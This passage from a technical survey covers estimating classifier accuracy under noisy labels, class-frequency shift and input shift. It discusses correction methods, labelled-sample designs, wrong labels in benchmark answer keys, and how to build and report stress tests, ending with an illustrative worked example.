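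Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes instead of one answer, shows more clearly how much a noisy threshold can cost. The method fits a threshold on validation data so that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, a share $\eta$ of the labels is redrawn at random from all $K$ classes, which makes a share $\varepsilon=\eta(K-1)/K$ of them wrong. If a threshold gives sets with an average of $S$ classes, a random label falls in the set with probability $S/K$. The share of true labels that the sets contain, $F$, therefore follows from the share of noisy labels, $\tilde F$:

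$$F=\frac{\tilde F-\eta S/K}{1-\eta}.$$

With 20% of ImageNet's labels redrawn at random, the uncorrected method produced sets averaging 501 of the 1,000 classes. The sets were this large because, to contain 90% of the noisy labels, they had to contain nearly all of the 80% left unchanged and half of the random ones, which takes half the classes. Correcting the threshold reduced the average to 3.6 classes, the same as with clean labels, and the sets still contained the true class 90% of the time.

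Penso and colleagues also add a safety margin that guarantees the chosen probability for nearly every validation sample. With 25,000 ImageNet examples, the margin was 1.9 points and the sets grew to 4.8 classes. Two earlier methods needed margins of 17.7 and 46.6 points, which pushed the target above 100% and made their sets include every class. The small margin applies only to uniform noise, and Penso and colleagues acknowledge that no existing margin is effective for a general noise matrix.

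These experiments measured calibration and set size, not accuracy estimates on shifted data. There appears to be no published test of ATC or DoC with a noise-corrected source accuracy, so the argument for correcting them is based on their formulas.

### Estimating class frequencies in the target

Under pure label shift, which leaves the accuracy $a_k$ on each class unchanged, the target accuracy is

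$$A_T=\sum_k\pi_t(k)\,a_k.$$

Even when the target frequencies $\pi_t$ are unknown, this formula bounds the accuracy. The two-class classifier from earlier sections is right on 95% of one class and 65% of the other, so its accuracy must lie between 65% and 95%.

**From the confusion matrix.** The oldest way to find the frequencies starts from how often the classifier predicts each class. With $q_{kj}$ the probability of predicting class $j$ for an example of class $k$, measured on the source, the share of target predictions in class $j$ is

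$$\hat\pi(j)=\sum_k\pi_t(k)\,q_{kj}.$$

There is one equation per class, so one can solve them for $\pi_t$. Moreo calls the method adjusted classify and count and notes that machine-learning researchers later rediscovered it as black-box shift estimation. Suppose the two-class classifier puts 95% of first-class examples and 35% of second-class examples in the first class. If it puts 89% of a target in the first class, then that class makes up $(0.89-0.35)/(0.95-0.35)=90\%$ of the target. The estimated accuracy is $0.9\times95+0.1\times65=92\%$, which equals the true accuracy.

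With 1,000 target examples, the estimated class frequency has a standard error of about 1.7 points. This adds only 0.5 points to the standard error of the accuracy estimate, because the two class accuracies differ by 30 points. The error can be larger when a class is rare in the source but common in the target. If the source validation set has only 20 examples of a class with 65% accuracy, the standard error of that class's accuracy is nearly 11 points. If the class makes up half of the target, this contributes more than five points to the standard error of the overall accuracy estimate.

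Solving the equations can also give impossible frequencies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives an example with two classes, in which a classifier is right on 80% of each class but assigns every example in a small target set to the first class. The equations then give frequencies of 4/3 for the first class and −1/3 for the second. Sipka and colleagues instead search among valid frequencies for those that make the observed prediction counts most probable. This method also works when the equations have no unique solution, and they report better results than existing methods in most of their tests.

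**Expectation-maximisation (EM)** estimates the target's class frequencies from the classifier's probabilities instead of its confusion matrix. It starts with the source frequencies as its estimate and repeats two steps. First, it multiplies each target example's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's estimated frequency to its source frequency, then rescales the example's probabilities to add up to 1. Second, it averages the new probabilities over all target examples to update the estimated frequencies.

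On the balanced source, the two-class classifier's calibrated probability for the first class would be 73.1% when it predicts that class and 7.1% when it predicts the second. On the 90/10 target, the estimated frequency of the first class rises from 50% to 65.8%, 76.1% and 82.0% in the first three rounds, and eventually reaches 90%.

EM needs well-calibrated probabilities for every class, not just the predicted one. If the same classifier instead outputs uncalibrated confidences of 90% and 70%, EM converges to 100% for the first class. Sipka and colleagues cite evidence that temperature scaling is not enough and that adding a separate correction term for each class works better. Fitting these terms requires source labels, so label noise can affect this step too.

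Tasche (2017) shows in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that the confusion-matrix method and EM recover the true class frequencies under pure label shift, given unlimited data and a known source distribution. A third method, CDE-Iterate, can fail to recover them even under these conditions.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes LEIP, which avoids EM's repeated averaging. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the most confident target examples. It then goes through the remaining examples in order of falling confidence, adjusts each one's probabilities to the class frequencies counted so far, and adds its most probable class to the count. Finally, it adjusts all the examples' probabilities to the resulting frequencies and counts again. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, LEIP was consistently more accurate than EM across levels of label shift and calibration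 methods.

Classifiers are very accurate on both of those image sets, as LEIP assumes. When a class overlaps heavily with a common one, counting only the most probable class can reduce its estimated frequency to zero. For example, if the first class makes up 10% of the target, only 23% of the two-class classifier's first-class predictions are correct. Even with the correct frequencies, the last pass would therefore move all of those predictions to the second class and estimate the frequencies as 0/100 instead of 10/90.

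A hospital might also use the estimated frequencies to improve the classifier's predictions. Sipka and colleagues gained 1.1% and 3.4% in accuracy this way on two naturally imbalanced tasks. Adjusting the predictions changes the classifier's accuracy on each class, so the hospital would have to measure those accuracies again before using them in the formula.

### When the inputs change as well

None of these corrections is reliable if a new camera or a different patient group changes how examples within a class look. Suppose the target is balanced, as the source was, but accuracy on the second class has fallen from 65% to 45%. The classifier now puts 75% of examples in the first class, up from 65% on the source. The confusion-matrix method treats this increase as a change in class frequencies and estimates that the first class makes up 67% of the target. Its accuracy estimate is 85%, which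 is further from the true accuracy of 70% than the uncorrected source accuracy of 80%.

This case can't be detected from the data, because a system with as many equations as unknowns usually has a solution that fits the predictions perfectly. Moreo describes methods that instead compare whole histograms of the classifier's probabilities. The histograms have more bins than there are class frequencies to estimate, so if even the best fit is poor, something besides the class mix may have changed.

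Averaging calibrated probabilities over the target data gives accurate class frequencies under covariate shift, as Moreo notes, but not under label shift. In the earlier example of scans with a dark patch, the average estimates that 38.75% of the patients are sick, which is exact under covariate shift, while the confusion-matrix method estimates 20%, which is exact under label shift.

### Estimated frequencies in spread-based scores

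Estimated frequencies could also repair scores that mistake class skew for failure. Confidence optimal transport (COT) can take them as its reference in place of the source frequencies. On the 90/10 target, this raises COT's accuracy estimate for the two-class classifier from 56.6% to 87.4%, much closer to the true 92%. For the nuclear norm, one could divide the score by the value that a perfect, fully confident classifier would get at the estimated frequencies:

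$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_k\sqrt{\pi_t(k)}.$$

A correct reference can make the estimate worse. On a 10/90 target, it lowers COT's estimate for the same classifier from 74.6% to 53.4%, while the true accuracy is 68%. The remaining error comes from the classifier's confidence in its second-class predictions, which is only 70% even though 99% of them are right on this target.

The more serious problem is that estimating the reference from the classifier's own predictions is circular. Suppose blur makes a classifier assign 90% of a balanced two-class target set to one class with full confidence. COT with a balanced reference detects the failure. A reference taken from these predictions would also be 90/10, so COT would estimate zero error.

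The confusion-matrix method and EM reduce the circularity by using the source labels to account for the classifier's mistakes. But both assume pure label shift, so they can still treat the effect of the blur as a change in class frequencies. If the assumption holds, the hospital can reweight the class accuracies and doesn't need COT. An estimated reference is therefore least reliable where a spread-based score would be most useful. Class frequencies obtained independently of the classifier avoid this problem.

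### When noise and skew occur together

Noisy source labels can make the correction for class frequencies inaccurate even under pure label shift. In the earlier two-class example, suppose the source is balanced, the target is split 90/10, and the source validation labels have 10% symmetric noise. Of the source examples labelled as the first class, 90% belong to it and 10% belong to the second, so the classifier predicts "first" for $0.9\times95+0.1\times35=89\%$ of them. Among those labelled as the second class, it predicts "first" for $0.1\times95+0.9\times35=41\%$.

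The model also predicts "first" for 89% of the target, so the estimated frequency of the first class is $(0.89-0.41)/(0.89-0.41)=100\%$. The true frequency is 90%, but the method returns 100% because the target has the same mix of true classes as the source examples labelled "first". The estimated accuracy is the measured accuracy on that group, 89%, but the true accuracy is 92%. On a 95/5 target, the estimated frequency would be 106%.

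Correcting only the frequencies would make the accuracy estimate worse. The true 90/10 mix and the noisy class accuracies of 89% and 59% give an estimate of 86%, which is six points too low. The uncorrected estimate is only three points too low because it puts too much weight on the easier class, which partly offsets the low class accuracies. The hospital should therefore correct the table of predictions and labels for noise first, and then solve for the frequencies. In this example, that order gives the exact class accuracies (95% and 65%), class mix (90/10) and overall accuracy (92%).

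The problem is far worse for rare classes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 source patients have a disease and 5% of all labels are flipped. Of the 100 sick patients, 95 keep the right label, but 495 healthy patients are also labelled sick. Only about 16% of the patients labelled sick actually have the disease, so even a perfect classifier would have a measured accuracy of about 16% on that group. If an outbreak raised the true share of sick patients in the target to 20%, the confusion-matrix method would estimate that share as 124%.

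Correcting for this noise requires a very accurate estimate of the noise rate, because a one-point error that hardly mattered for overall accuracy can double the estimated size of the rare class or remove it. The disease appears in 5.9% of the labels. Assuming 5% noise recovers the true frequency of 1%, but assuming 4% gives 2.1%, and assuming 6% gives a negative frequency.

Penso's experiments show a related failure in practice. Both the training and validation labels were noisy, and a noise-robust training method estimated the noise matrix. More than 60% of the images in the full chest X-ray collection belong to one class, "no finding", and removing that class made the collection roughly balanced. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

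| Chest X-ray data | Noise rate | Noisy labels, no correction | Correction, estimated matrix | Correction, known matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, imbalanced | 5% | 5.86 | 12.8 | 4.29 |
| Full, imbalanced | 10% | 6.81 | 9.65 | 4.42 |
| Full, imbalanced | 20% | 12.02 | 7.28 | 4.64 |
| Roughly balanced | 5% | 5.91 | 5.27 | 3.20 |
| Roughly balanced | 10% | 7.35 | 6.08 | 3.40 |
| Roughly balanced | 20% | 10.48 | 6.43 | 3.33 |

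On the imbalanced data, correcting with the estimated matrix gave worse results than not correcting at noise rates of 5% and 10%. Correcting with the known matrix helped in every case, so the problem was the estimate. Penso attributes the poor estimate to the imbalance and knows of no reliable way to estimate a noise matrix from imbalanced data. This is direct evidence against correcting for noise automatically when classes are imbalanced, although it covers only one imbalanced collection and measures calibration rather than accuracy estimates.

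### Labelling a small sample of the target

A small random sample of correctly labelled target examples avoids all these assumptions. It gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy under any kind of shift, and its precision is easy to calculate. If the true accuracy is 80%, 100 labels give a standard error of 4 percentage points and an average absolute error of about 3.2.

A small random sample of labels can match a label-free estimate. In the comparison of 18 dataset settings by Li, Zhao and colleagues, ATC was off by 8.45 points on average. If true accuracy is 80%, about 15 random labels give the same average error. The MOVAL ensemble, which calibrates each class separately, had an error of 3.9 points on skin lesions, which takes about 70 labels to match. A hospital that can label 100 or 200 cases should therefore usually trust that sample over any label-free correction, unless it has strong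 evidence that the correction's assumptions hold.

The labels have to be correct, however. On the 90/10 target, 10% symmetric noise in the sample would lower the measured accuracy from 92% to 83.6%, however large the sample. With 100 correct labels, the standard error is only 2.7 points, so they give a better estimate than 1,000 labels with this noise. Labeling must also be repeated, because a sample describes one site at one time, and halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. For a company that monitors hundreds of sites every week, label-free estimates can still help to decide where to collect labels.

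Stratified sampling chooses which examples to label by dividing the target into groups, for example by predicted class, and sampling each in proportion to its size. On the 90/10 target, the two-class classifier is right on 96% of its first-class predictions and 59% of its second-class ones. With stratification by predicted class, 100 labels estimate accuracy as precisely as about 122 random ones. The second group contains only 11% of the examples, but giving it 24 of the 100 labels makes the estimate as precise as one from about 143 random labels.

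Importance sampling instead labels likely errors more often and gives each one less weight to compensate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two. With $w_j$ the share of the target in group $j$, $n_j$ the number of labels there, and $z_i$ equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

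$$\hat e=\sum_j w_j\,\frac1{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} z_i\,\frac{p_j(x_i)}{q_j(x_i)}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of drawing the example at random within the group, and $q_j$ is the probability actually used.

They tested the designs on six datasets and compared each design's mean squared error with that of random sampling. The figures below show how many randomly sampled labels were needed, per label chosen by the design, to reach the same error.

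| Data and number of labels | Importance sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits), 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default, 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

The largest gain Marsigli and Lopez de Haro highlight came from MNIST, where the classifier was wrong on only 1% of images. With the combined design, 100 labels estimated accuracy about as well as 900 random ones. Random sampling is inefficient when errors are this rare because 100 randomly chosen images include only one misclassified image on average. The combined design is safer than importance sampling alone when the classifier's confidence predicts errors poorly, as on the breast-cancer data, but they stress that it does not always perform best.

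**Combining labels with a label-free estimate.** Prediction-powered correction uses the unlabelled data as well. In the form that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives for a related problem, it starts from the accuracy on the labelled sample, $\bar Y$, and adds an adjustment:

$$\hat A_T=\bar Y+\lambda\,(C_T-C_L).$$

When confidence serves as the label-free guess, $C_T$ is its average on the whole target and $C_L$ is its average on the labelled sample. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to reduce the variance. Suppose the classifier is right on 160 of 200 labelled photographs, and its average confidence is 88% on those 200 and 86% on all 10,000. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $80+(86-88)=78\%$. The correction lowers the estimate because the labelled photographs happened to be slightly easier than the target as a whole. The classifier's overconfidence cancels out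 because it affects both averages.

The gain depends on how well confidence predicts which answers are right. With a large target and the best $\lambda$, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between confidence and correctness. At $\rho=0.5$, 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 267 labels used alone. At $\rho=0.2$, which a severe shift could easily cause, the equivalent is 208. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) extends the approach to choosing settings, such as confidence thresholds, with a guaranteed limit on the risk.

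**Labels from a language model.** Where experts are too expensive, a language model can judge whether each answer is right, but its judgements are another kind of noisy label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the reported accuracy $\hat p$ with the same inversion:

$$\hat A=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the right answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of the wrong ones. If these shares are 90% and 70% and the judge accepts 78% of all answers, the corrected accuracy is 80%. Estimating the two shares requires a human-labeled sample, and the correction becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance. The correction also does not work when a judge that looks for failures reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that such a report cannot put an upper bound on the true failure rate without independent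 human labels.

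## How to design and report a stress test

A stress test makes one condition worse by a known amount and measures how much less accurate an estimator becomes. The result is useful only if readers can tell which condition the researchers changed. Peng and colleagues write in their abstract that meta-distribution energy (MDE), their energy score, adapts easily to "noisy- or imbalanced- labels". Their imbalance test does change the class frequencies, but the test they call "strongly noisy" changes the images and none of the labels. It alters the images of four natural test sets with Cutout (which blanks out part of an image), Shear (which slants it), Equalize (which evens out its brightness levels) and ColorTemperature.

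MDE's error stayed below 5.92 points on the altered images and was lower than the nuclear norm's. Peng and colleagues also made sure that none of the alterations overlapped with the corruptions used to fit their regression line, so the test is good evidence about unfamiliar changes to the inputs. It provides no evidence about wrong labels, because it changed neither the classifier's training nor the accuracies used to fit the line. Wrong labels can affect MDE's estimates only through those two, since its score needs no labels.

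Noise can enter a test in four places.

| Where the noise enters | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Training labels | The classifier, including its true accuracy, its mistakes and its confidences |
| Source validation labels | Whatever the estimator fits to them, such as a threshold or a temperature |
| Scoring labels | Only the accuracy that researchers compare with the estimate |
| Inputs | The classifier's outputs and usually its true accuracy |

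Researchers should report where they added label noise, because they can easily add it in several places accidentally. Corrupting a dataset's labels before splitting it into training, validation and test sets adds noise in three of the four places at once.

### Errors in the scoring labels

Symmetric errors in the scoring labels change measured accuracy by the same formula as symmetric errors in the source validation labels. With ten classes, a true accuracy of 90% and 3% of the scoring labels wrong, the scored accuracy is $0.9\times0.97+0.1\times0.03/9=87.3\%$. An estimator that correctly returns 90% then seems 2.7 points too high, and one that returns 87.3% seems exact.

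Errors are harder to detect when the source and scoring labels contain the same noise. With 10% symmetric noise in both, DoC returns 81.1% on a target that resembles the source, and the scored accuracy is also 81.1%. The estimate appears exact, but the true accuracy is 90%, so it is 8.9 points too low. On a harder target with a true accuracy of 70%, where DoC would have been exact with correct labels, it returns 61.1% and the scored accuracy is 63.3%. The error appears to be 2.2 points but is still 8.9. Score plus regression can hide the error completely, because the noise applies the same linear transformation to its estimates and the scored accuracies.

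Shared label errors are common because datasets are built from earlier datasets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that benchmark makers copy labels, including wrong ones, into later benchmarks. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for ImageNet. The corrupted versions of ImageNet reuse its photographs and their original labels. If a test takes its source validation set from ImageNet and its target set from a corrupted copy, the same picture can have the same wrong label in both.

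Three groups have measured how many labels are wrong in well-known test sets. Northcutt and colleagues had people check only the labels an algorithm flagged, so their figures are minimums. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ImageNet's labels with two human relabelings of the whole validation set, one of them by Volkov and colleagues. For *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), medical crowd workers judged whether the diagnoses attached to 16,577 skin photographs were clearly wrong.

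| Test set | Share of wrong labels | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, compared with about 50 human votes per image | 0.8% | Guo |
| IMDB, film reviews | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| QuickDraw, sketches | 10.12% | Northcutt and colleagues |
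| ImageNet, two relabelings | 11.1% and 15.7% | Guo |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin conditions | 32% | Gröger and colleagues |

Even the error rate is uncertain, since the two ImageNet relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, partly because many photographs show several objects. The effect on accuracy is also hard to predict from the rate. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, which would lower the measured accuracy of a classifier with 80% true accuracy by almost ten points if the errors were symmetric. Yet the new labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained networks by at most 1.2%, compared with 5–6% for models that handle both text and images. Corrected errors are not the only cause of these gains, because the new scoring also accepts any object in the picture. Faulty scoring labels may therefore make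 an estimator look better on one kind of model than on the other when a stress test covers both.

Corrections to language-model benchmarks show how much errors in an answer key can distort measured accuracy. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, many of the physics questions were flawed. After experts excluded these and corrected the grading, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.28% to 78.66%, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Someone who checked an accuracy estimate against the old key could have blamed the estimator for a gap of up to 31 points. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had errors in 42% of them. Its maintainers corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

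Researchers who want a difficult target should not build it from examples that classifiers get wrong. A correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong, so this selection collects mislabeled examples. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, and 61% of those that could be clearly judged had a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built this way, takes half of its images from ImageNet, and 32% of that half have no correct answer among their accepted labels. A classifier that named only objects actually in the image could score at most 68% on that half.

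Measured accuracy also depends on how one corrects such an answer key. When Guo added the right classes to the accepted answers and kept the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only classes that annotators had found in the image, and left out images with none, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Selecting images that models get wrong does not always raise the share of wrong labels. In ImageNet-A, which people also screened by hand, one annotator found about 10% of 140 labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

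The simplest protection is to score on a dataset with few label errors. For a model with 90% accuracy, CIFAR-10's label error rate of 0.8% would create a false gap of only 0.7 points if the errors were symmetric. For other data, an expert should check a random sample of the scoring labels, and the write-up should include the error rate in that sample. Software cannot yet do this check for skin photographs. Gröger and colleagues measured how well several programs ranked wrong labels above right ones, where chance would give 50%. Confident learning, the method Northcutt and colleagues used to flag errors, scored 48.1%, and the best program scored 58.3%.

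### Choosing the noise

A test should include symmetric noise, noise that depends on the class and noise that falls on hard examples, because their effects differ. The report should give the noise rate as the share of labels that are actually wrong.

Types of label noise can differ in severity even at the same rate. In the earlier examples, a 10% rate lowered measured source accuracy by 2 to 8.9 points, depending on the type. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) addresses a similar problem in maps made from aerial and satellite images. It shifts labels sideways, makes them coarser, widens or narrows their boundaries, or omits objects, and adjusts each kind of error until the damaged labels overlap with the originals by about the same amount. Small differences in severity remained, and adjusting for them moved omission from third to first place among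 the four kinds on one dataset.

A write-up should report the fall in measured source accuracy, $A_S$, next to the noise rate, because that fall is the natural measure of severity for accuracy estimators. ATC and DoC use the validation labels only through $A_S$, so if no temperature scaling comes first, two kinds of validation noise that lower $A_S$ equally give exactly the same estimates. A researcher can therefore test these two estimators by varying $A_S$ alone, which can save a lot of work. The type of noise matters beyond its effect on $A_S$ for class-specific corrections, score plus regression, and the class frequencies that COT uses.

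A stress test should use the same noisy labels for every estimator, not just the same noise rate. Otherwise, one estimator may do better only because its random draw of wrong labels was easier. The geospatial study, for example, compares models only on the same set of corrupted labels.

Artificial noise is easy to repeat but may not resemble real mistakes. Gröger and colleagues point out that studies corrupt their data in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. At least one condition should therefore use real human labeling errors. One candidate is CIFAR-10N, a set of human annotations of CIFAR-10. Gröger and colleagues report that 9.1% of its labels are wrong.

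### Choosing the class frequencies

In long-tailed tests, class sizes fall from the first class in a list to the last. If every run uses the same order, the common classes may also happen to be the easy ones, and the test cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. Peng and colleagues do not mention changing the order in the section that describes their imbalance test.

An invented example shows how much the order can matter. A classifier's accuracy on ten classes falls in steps of two points, from 95% on the easiest to 77% on the hardest. An estimator's error rises in steps of two points, from nine points too low on the easiest class to nine points too high on the hardest. These errors cancel on a balanced target. The formula for label shift gives the following results at an imbalance ratio of 0.1.

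| Order of the classes | True accuracy | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest class most common | 89.8% | −3.8 |
| Hardest class most common | 82.2% | +3.8 |
| Random order | 86% on average | Typically 1.3 in either direction |

A test with one fixed order could give any error between −3.8 and +3.8 points. Twenty random orders would show the typical error, and the two sorted orders would show the extremes.

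Researchers in quantification, the estimation of class frequencies, have a standard way to test class mixes other than long-tailed ones, called the artificial prevalence protocol. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) describes its early form for two classes, which set the share of the positive class to each value on a grid, such as 0%, 1%, 2%, up to 100%. Grids soon become impractical with more classes, because in steps of ten percentage points there are 11 possible mixes of two classes but 92,378 of ten.

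Later versions therefore draw the mix at random. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the plan for a quantification competition, uses the Kraemer algorithm, which makes every possible mix equally likely. For $K$ classes, the algorithm draws $K-1$ random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them together with 0 and 1, and uses the gaps between neighbours as class frequencies. With four classes, the draws 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give frequencies of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%. Drawing four numbers and dividing each by their sum would give too many mixes that are nearly balanced.

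The second step is to draw a sample of fixed size with those frequencies. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) follows this procedure, with no overlap between the training data, the validation pool and the test pool. The size should stay fixed because scores such as COT and MDE can change with the number of examples alone. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in every class, so samples of 1,000 images can have any class mix without repeating an image. *QuaPy* (2021) is free software for this kind of sampling. Users can set the sample size, the number of repetitions and the random seed, and anyone with the same settings can recreate the samples.

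Uniform draws have a weakness when there are many classes. On average, the share of examples that would have to change class to restore balance is

$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)^K,$$

which is 25% for two classes, 35% for ten and 37% for a thousand. With a thousand classes, nearly every draw lies close to 37%, so the test never includes a mild skew. A Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter that controls how uneven the draws are, can fill this gap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* also describes "tweak-one" shift, which fixes the share of one class and divides the rest evenly among the others. That suits a clinic worried about an outbreak of one disease.

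Some quantification researchers object that random mixes are unrealistic. The alternative is to split time-stamped data into periods and keep the class frequencies that occurred in each, but few datasets allow this, they yield few samples, and the frequencies may hardly change. A better answer is to show how the error depends on the amount of shift, so that a hospital can look at the range it expects. Moreo plots error against the difference between the positive share in training and in the test sample, and adds bars for the number of samples at each distance because large shifts are rarer. If the training data are balanced, the difference cannot exceed 50 percentage points.

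A stress test should vary the class frequencies of the source as well as those of the target. The original two-class protocol varied both, but many later studies vary only the target's.

### Crossing noise, skew and input shift

An estimator can pass separate tests of two problems but fail when both occur together. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. They changed the population by including more users with low activity, and simulated a data fault by setting the recorded activity of half the users to zero. They then estimated the model's F1 in three ways. The table shows the average errors in points.

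| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Data fault | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the target, which works if the users have changed. The optimal transport method (unlike COT) matches each target example with a labelled one, assuming that only the recording has changed. Each method works very well on the problem it assumes, but does worse than assuming nothing has changed when the other problem is present, either alone or alongside its own.

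In their main experiments, Leest and colleagues crossed five population mixtures with several types of data fault on 12 tabular datasets. When values were missing, the error in estimated accuracy was 3.38 points when they assumed no change, 2.54 when they corrected only for the population, 2.69 when they corrected only for the fault, and 1.70 when they corrected for both. They knew which faults they had introduced, so a real system would probably gain less from these corrections. They left out faults in the labels because they argued that these affect only how performance is measured. That is true of the labels used for scoring, but their estimates also depend on a labelled reference set, and wrong labels in that set would distort the estimates.

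The same crossed design works for label noise and class skew. A full test for a ten-class problem could combine these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Place of the noise | Training labels, source validation labels, or both |
| Type of noise | Symmetric, class-dependent, or on hard examples |
| Noise rate | 5%, 10% or 20%, plus one condition with correct labels |
| Target class frequencies | Those of the source, long tails at ratios of 0.4 and 0.1 in random orders, or random draws |
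| Input shift | None, mild or severe |
| Scoring labels | Always as correct as possible |

This gives 28 label conditions, four kinds of class mix and three levels of input shift, or 336 combinations. Only noise in the training labels requires training new networks, so the full test needs only ten networks per random seed, or 50 for five seeds. The other conditions reuse these networks' outputs.

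DoC can serve as a check on the code. With correct training labels and no temperature scaling, the errors that validation noise and class skew cause in DoC add up. If the DoC error measured with both present differs from the sum of the separate errors, the researcher has made a mistake. For ATC, such a difference reflects a real interaction between noise and skew, because the number of target examples between the thresholds set with clean and noisy validation labels depends on the class mix.

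### What to report

For each estimator, a write-up should include:

- the signed error (the estimate minus the true accuracy) in every combination, since overestimates and underestimates have different consequences and can cancel in an average
- the MAE for each level of input shift, class skew and noise, not just one figure for the whole test
- the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate, with the conditions that caused them
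- the error for each class, from which readers can work out the result for their own class mix under label shift
- the same figures for a baseline that always returns the measured source accuracy
- intervals that cover new training runs, new draws of noise, new validation sets and new target samples
- $R^2$ and rank correlation only as a supplement, because both can miss the damage from wrong source labels.

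The baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. In Moreo's covariate-shift tests with the language model BERT, ATC had a larger average error than the baseline for three of the six pairs of review sites. For the pair in which both sites published film reviews, the error was 3.2 points for ATC and 2.4 for the baseline. On a loan dataset with missing values, Leest and colleagues found that the baseline estimated F1 better than their combined correction did.

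Because of sampling error, a difference between two estimators can be too small to be meaningful. At 90% accuracy, the accuracy of a random sample of 1,000 examples has a standard error of 0.95 points. Even an estimator that always returned the classifier's exact long-run accuracy would have an MAE of about 0.76 points on such samples. Two estimators with MAEs of 0.9 and 1.1 points are both close to that figure, so neither has much room to improve.

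More target samples reduce this error in the average, but not the error in the source accuracy. If the source validation set also has 1,000 examples, $A_S$ has its own standard error of 0.95 points, and DoC carries the same deviation into its estimate for every target. A hundred target samples with one validation set would therefore give a narrow interval around a shifted value. Similarly, 100 samples from each of five networks are not 500 independent results. Moreo's significance tests treat each sample separately, though many come from the same dataset and classifier, so small differences in those rankings may look more certain than they are.

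It also helps to fix the conditions, estimators and baselines before looking at the results. Guo did this and labelled every later analysis as a follow-up. With 336 combinations, a favoured estimator will nearly always win in some of them.

### A small worked test

A test with 12 combinations is enough to show why the separate figures matter. It uses a balanced source and the two-class classifier from the earlier examples. The classifier has accuracies of 95% and 65% on the two classes and confidences of 90% and 70% in its two predictions. The source validation labels are either all correct or have 10% symmetric noise, which lowers measured source accuracy from 80% to 74%. The target has one of three class mixes, with or without an input shift that lowers accuracy on the second class from 65% to 45%. The scoring labels are correct.

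The table gives signed errors in percentage points. Where there are two numbers, the first is for correct validation labels and the second is for noisy ones. All the numbers are illustrative. They are long-run averages calculated from the formulas, so they don't have the uncertainty intervals that a real test would need.

| Input shift | Class mix | True accuracy | Source accuracy as the estimate | Raw average confidence | DoC |
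|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 90/10 | 92% | −12 / −18 | −4.2 | −7.2 / −13.2 |
| No | 50/50 | 80% | 0 / −6 | +3 | 0 / −6 |
| No | 10/90 | 68% | +12 / +6 | +10.2 | +7.2 / +1.2 |
| Yes | 90/10 | 90% | −10 / −16 | −1.8 | −4.8 / −10.8 |
| Yes | 50/50 | 70% | +10 / +4 | +15 | +12 / +6 |
| Yes | 10/90 | 50% | +30 / +24 | +31.8 | +28.8 / +22.8 |

The next table summarises them.

| Estimator and validation labels | MAE, no input shift | MAE, input shift | MAE, all six targets | Mean signed error | Largest overestimate | Largest underestimate |
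|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, correct | 8.0 | 16.7 | 12.3 | +5.0 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| Source accuracy, noisy | 10.0 | 14.7 | 12.3 | −1.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Average confidence, either | 5.8 | 16.2 | 11.0 | +9.0 | 31.8 | 4.2 |
| DoC, correct | 4.8 | 15.2 | 10.0 | +6.0 | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| DoC, noisy | 6.8 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 13.2 |

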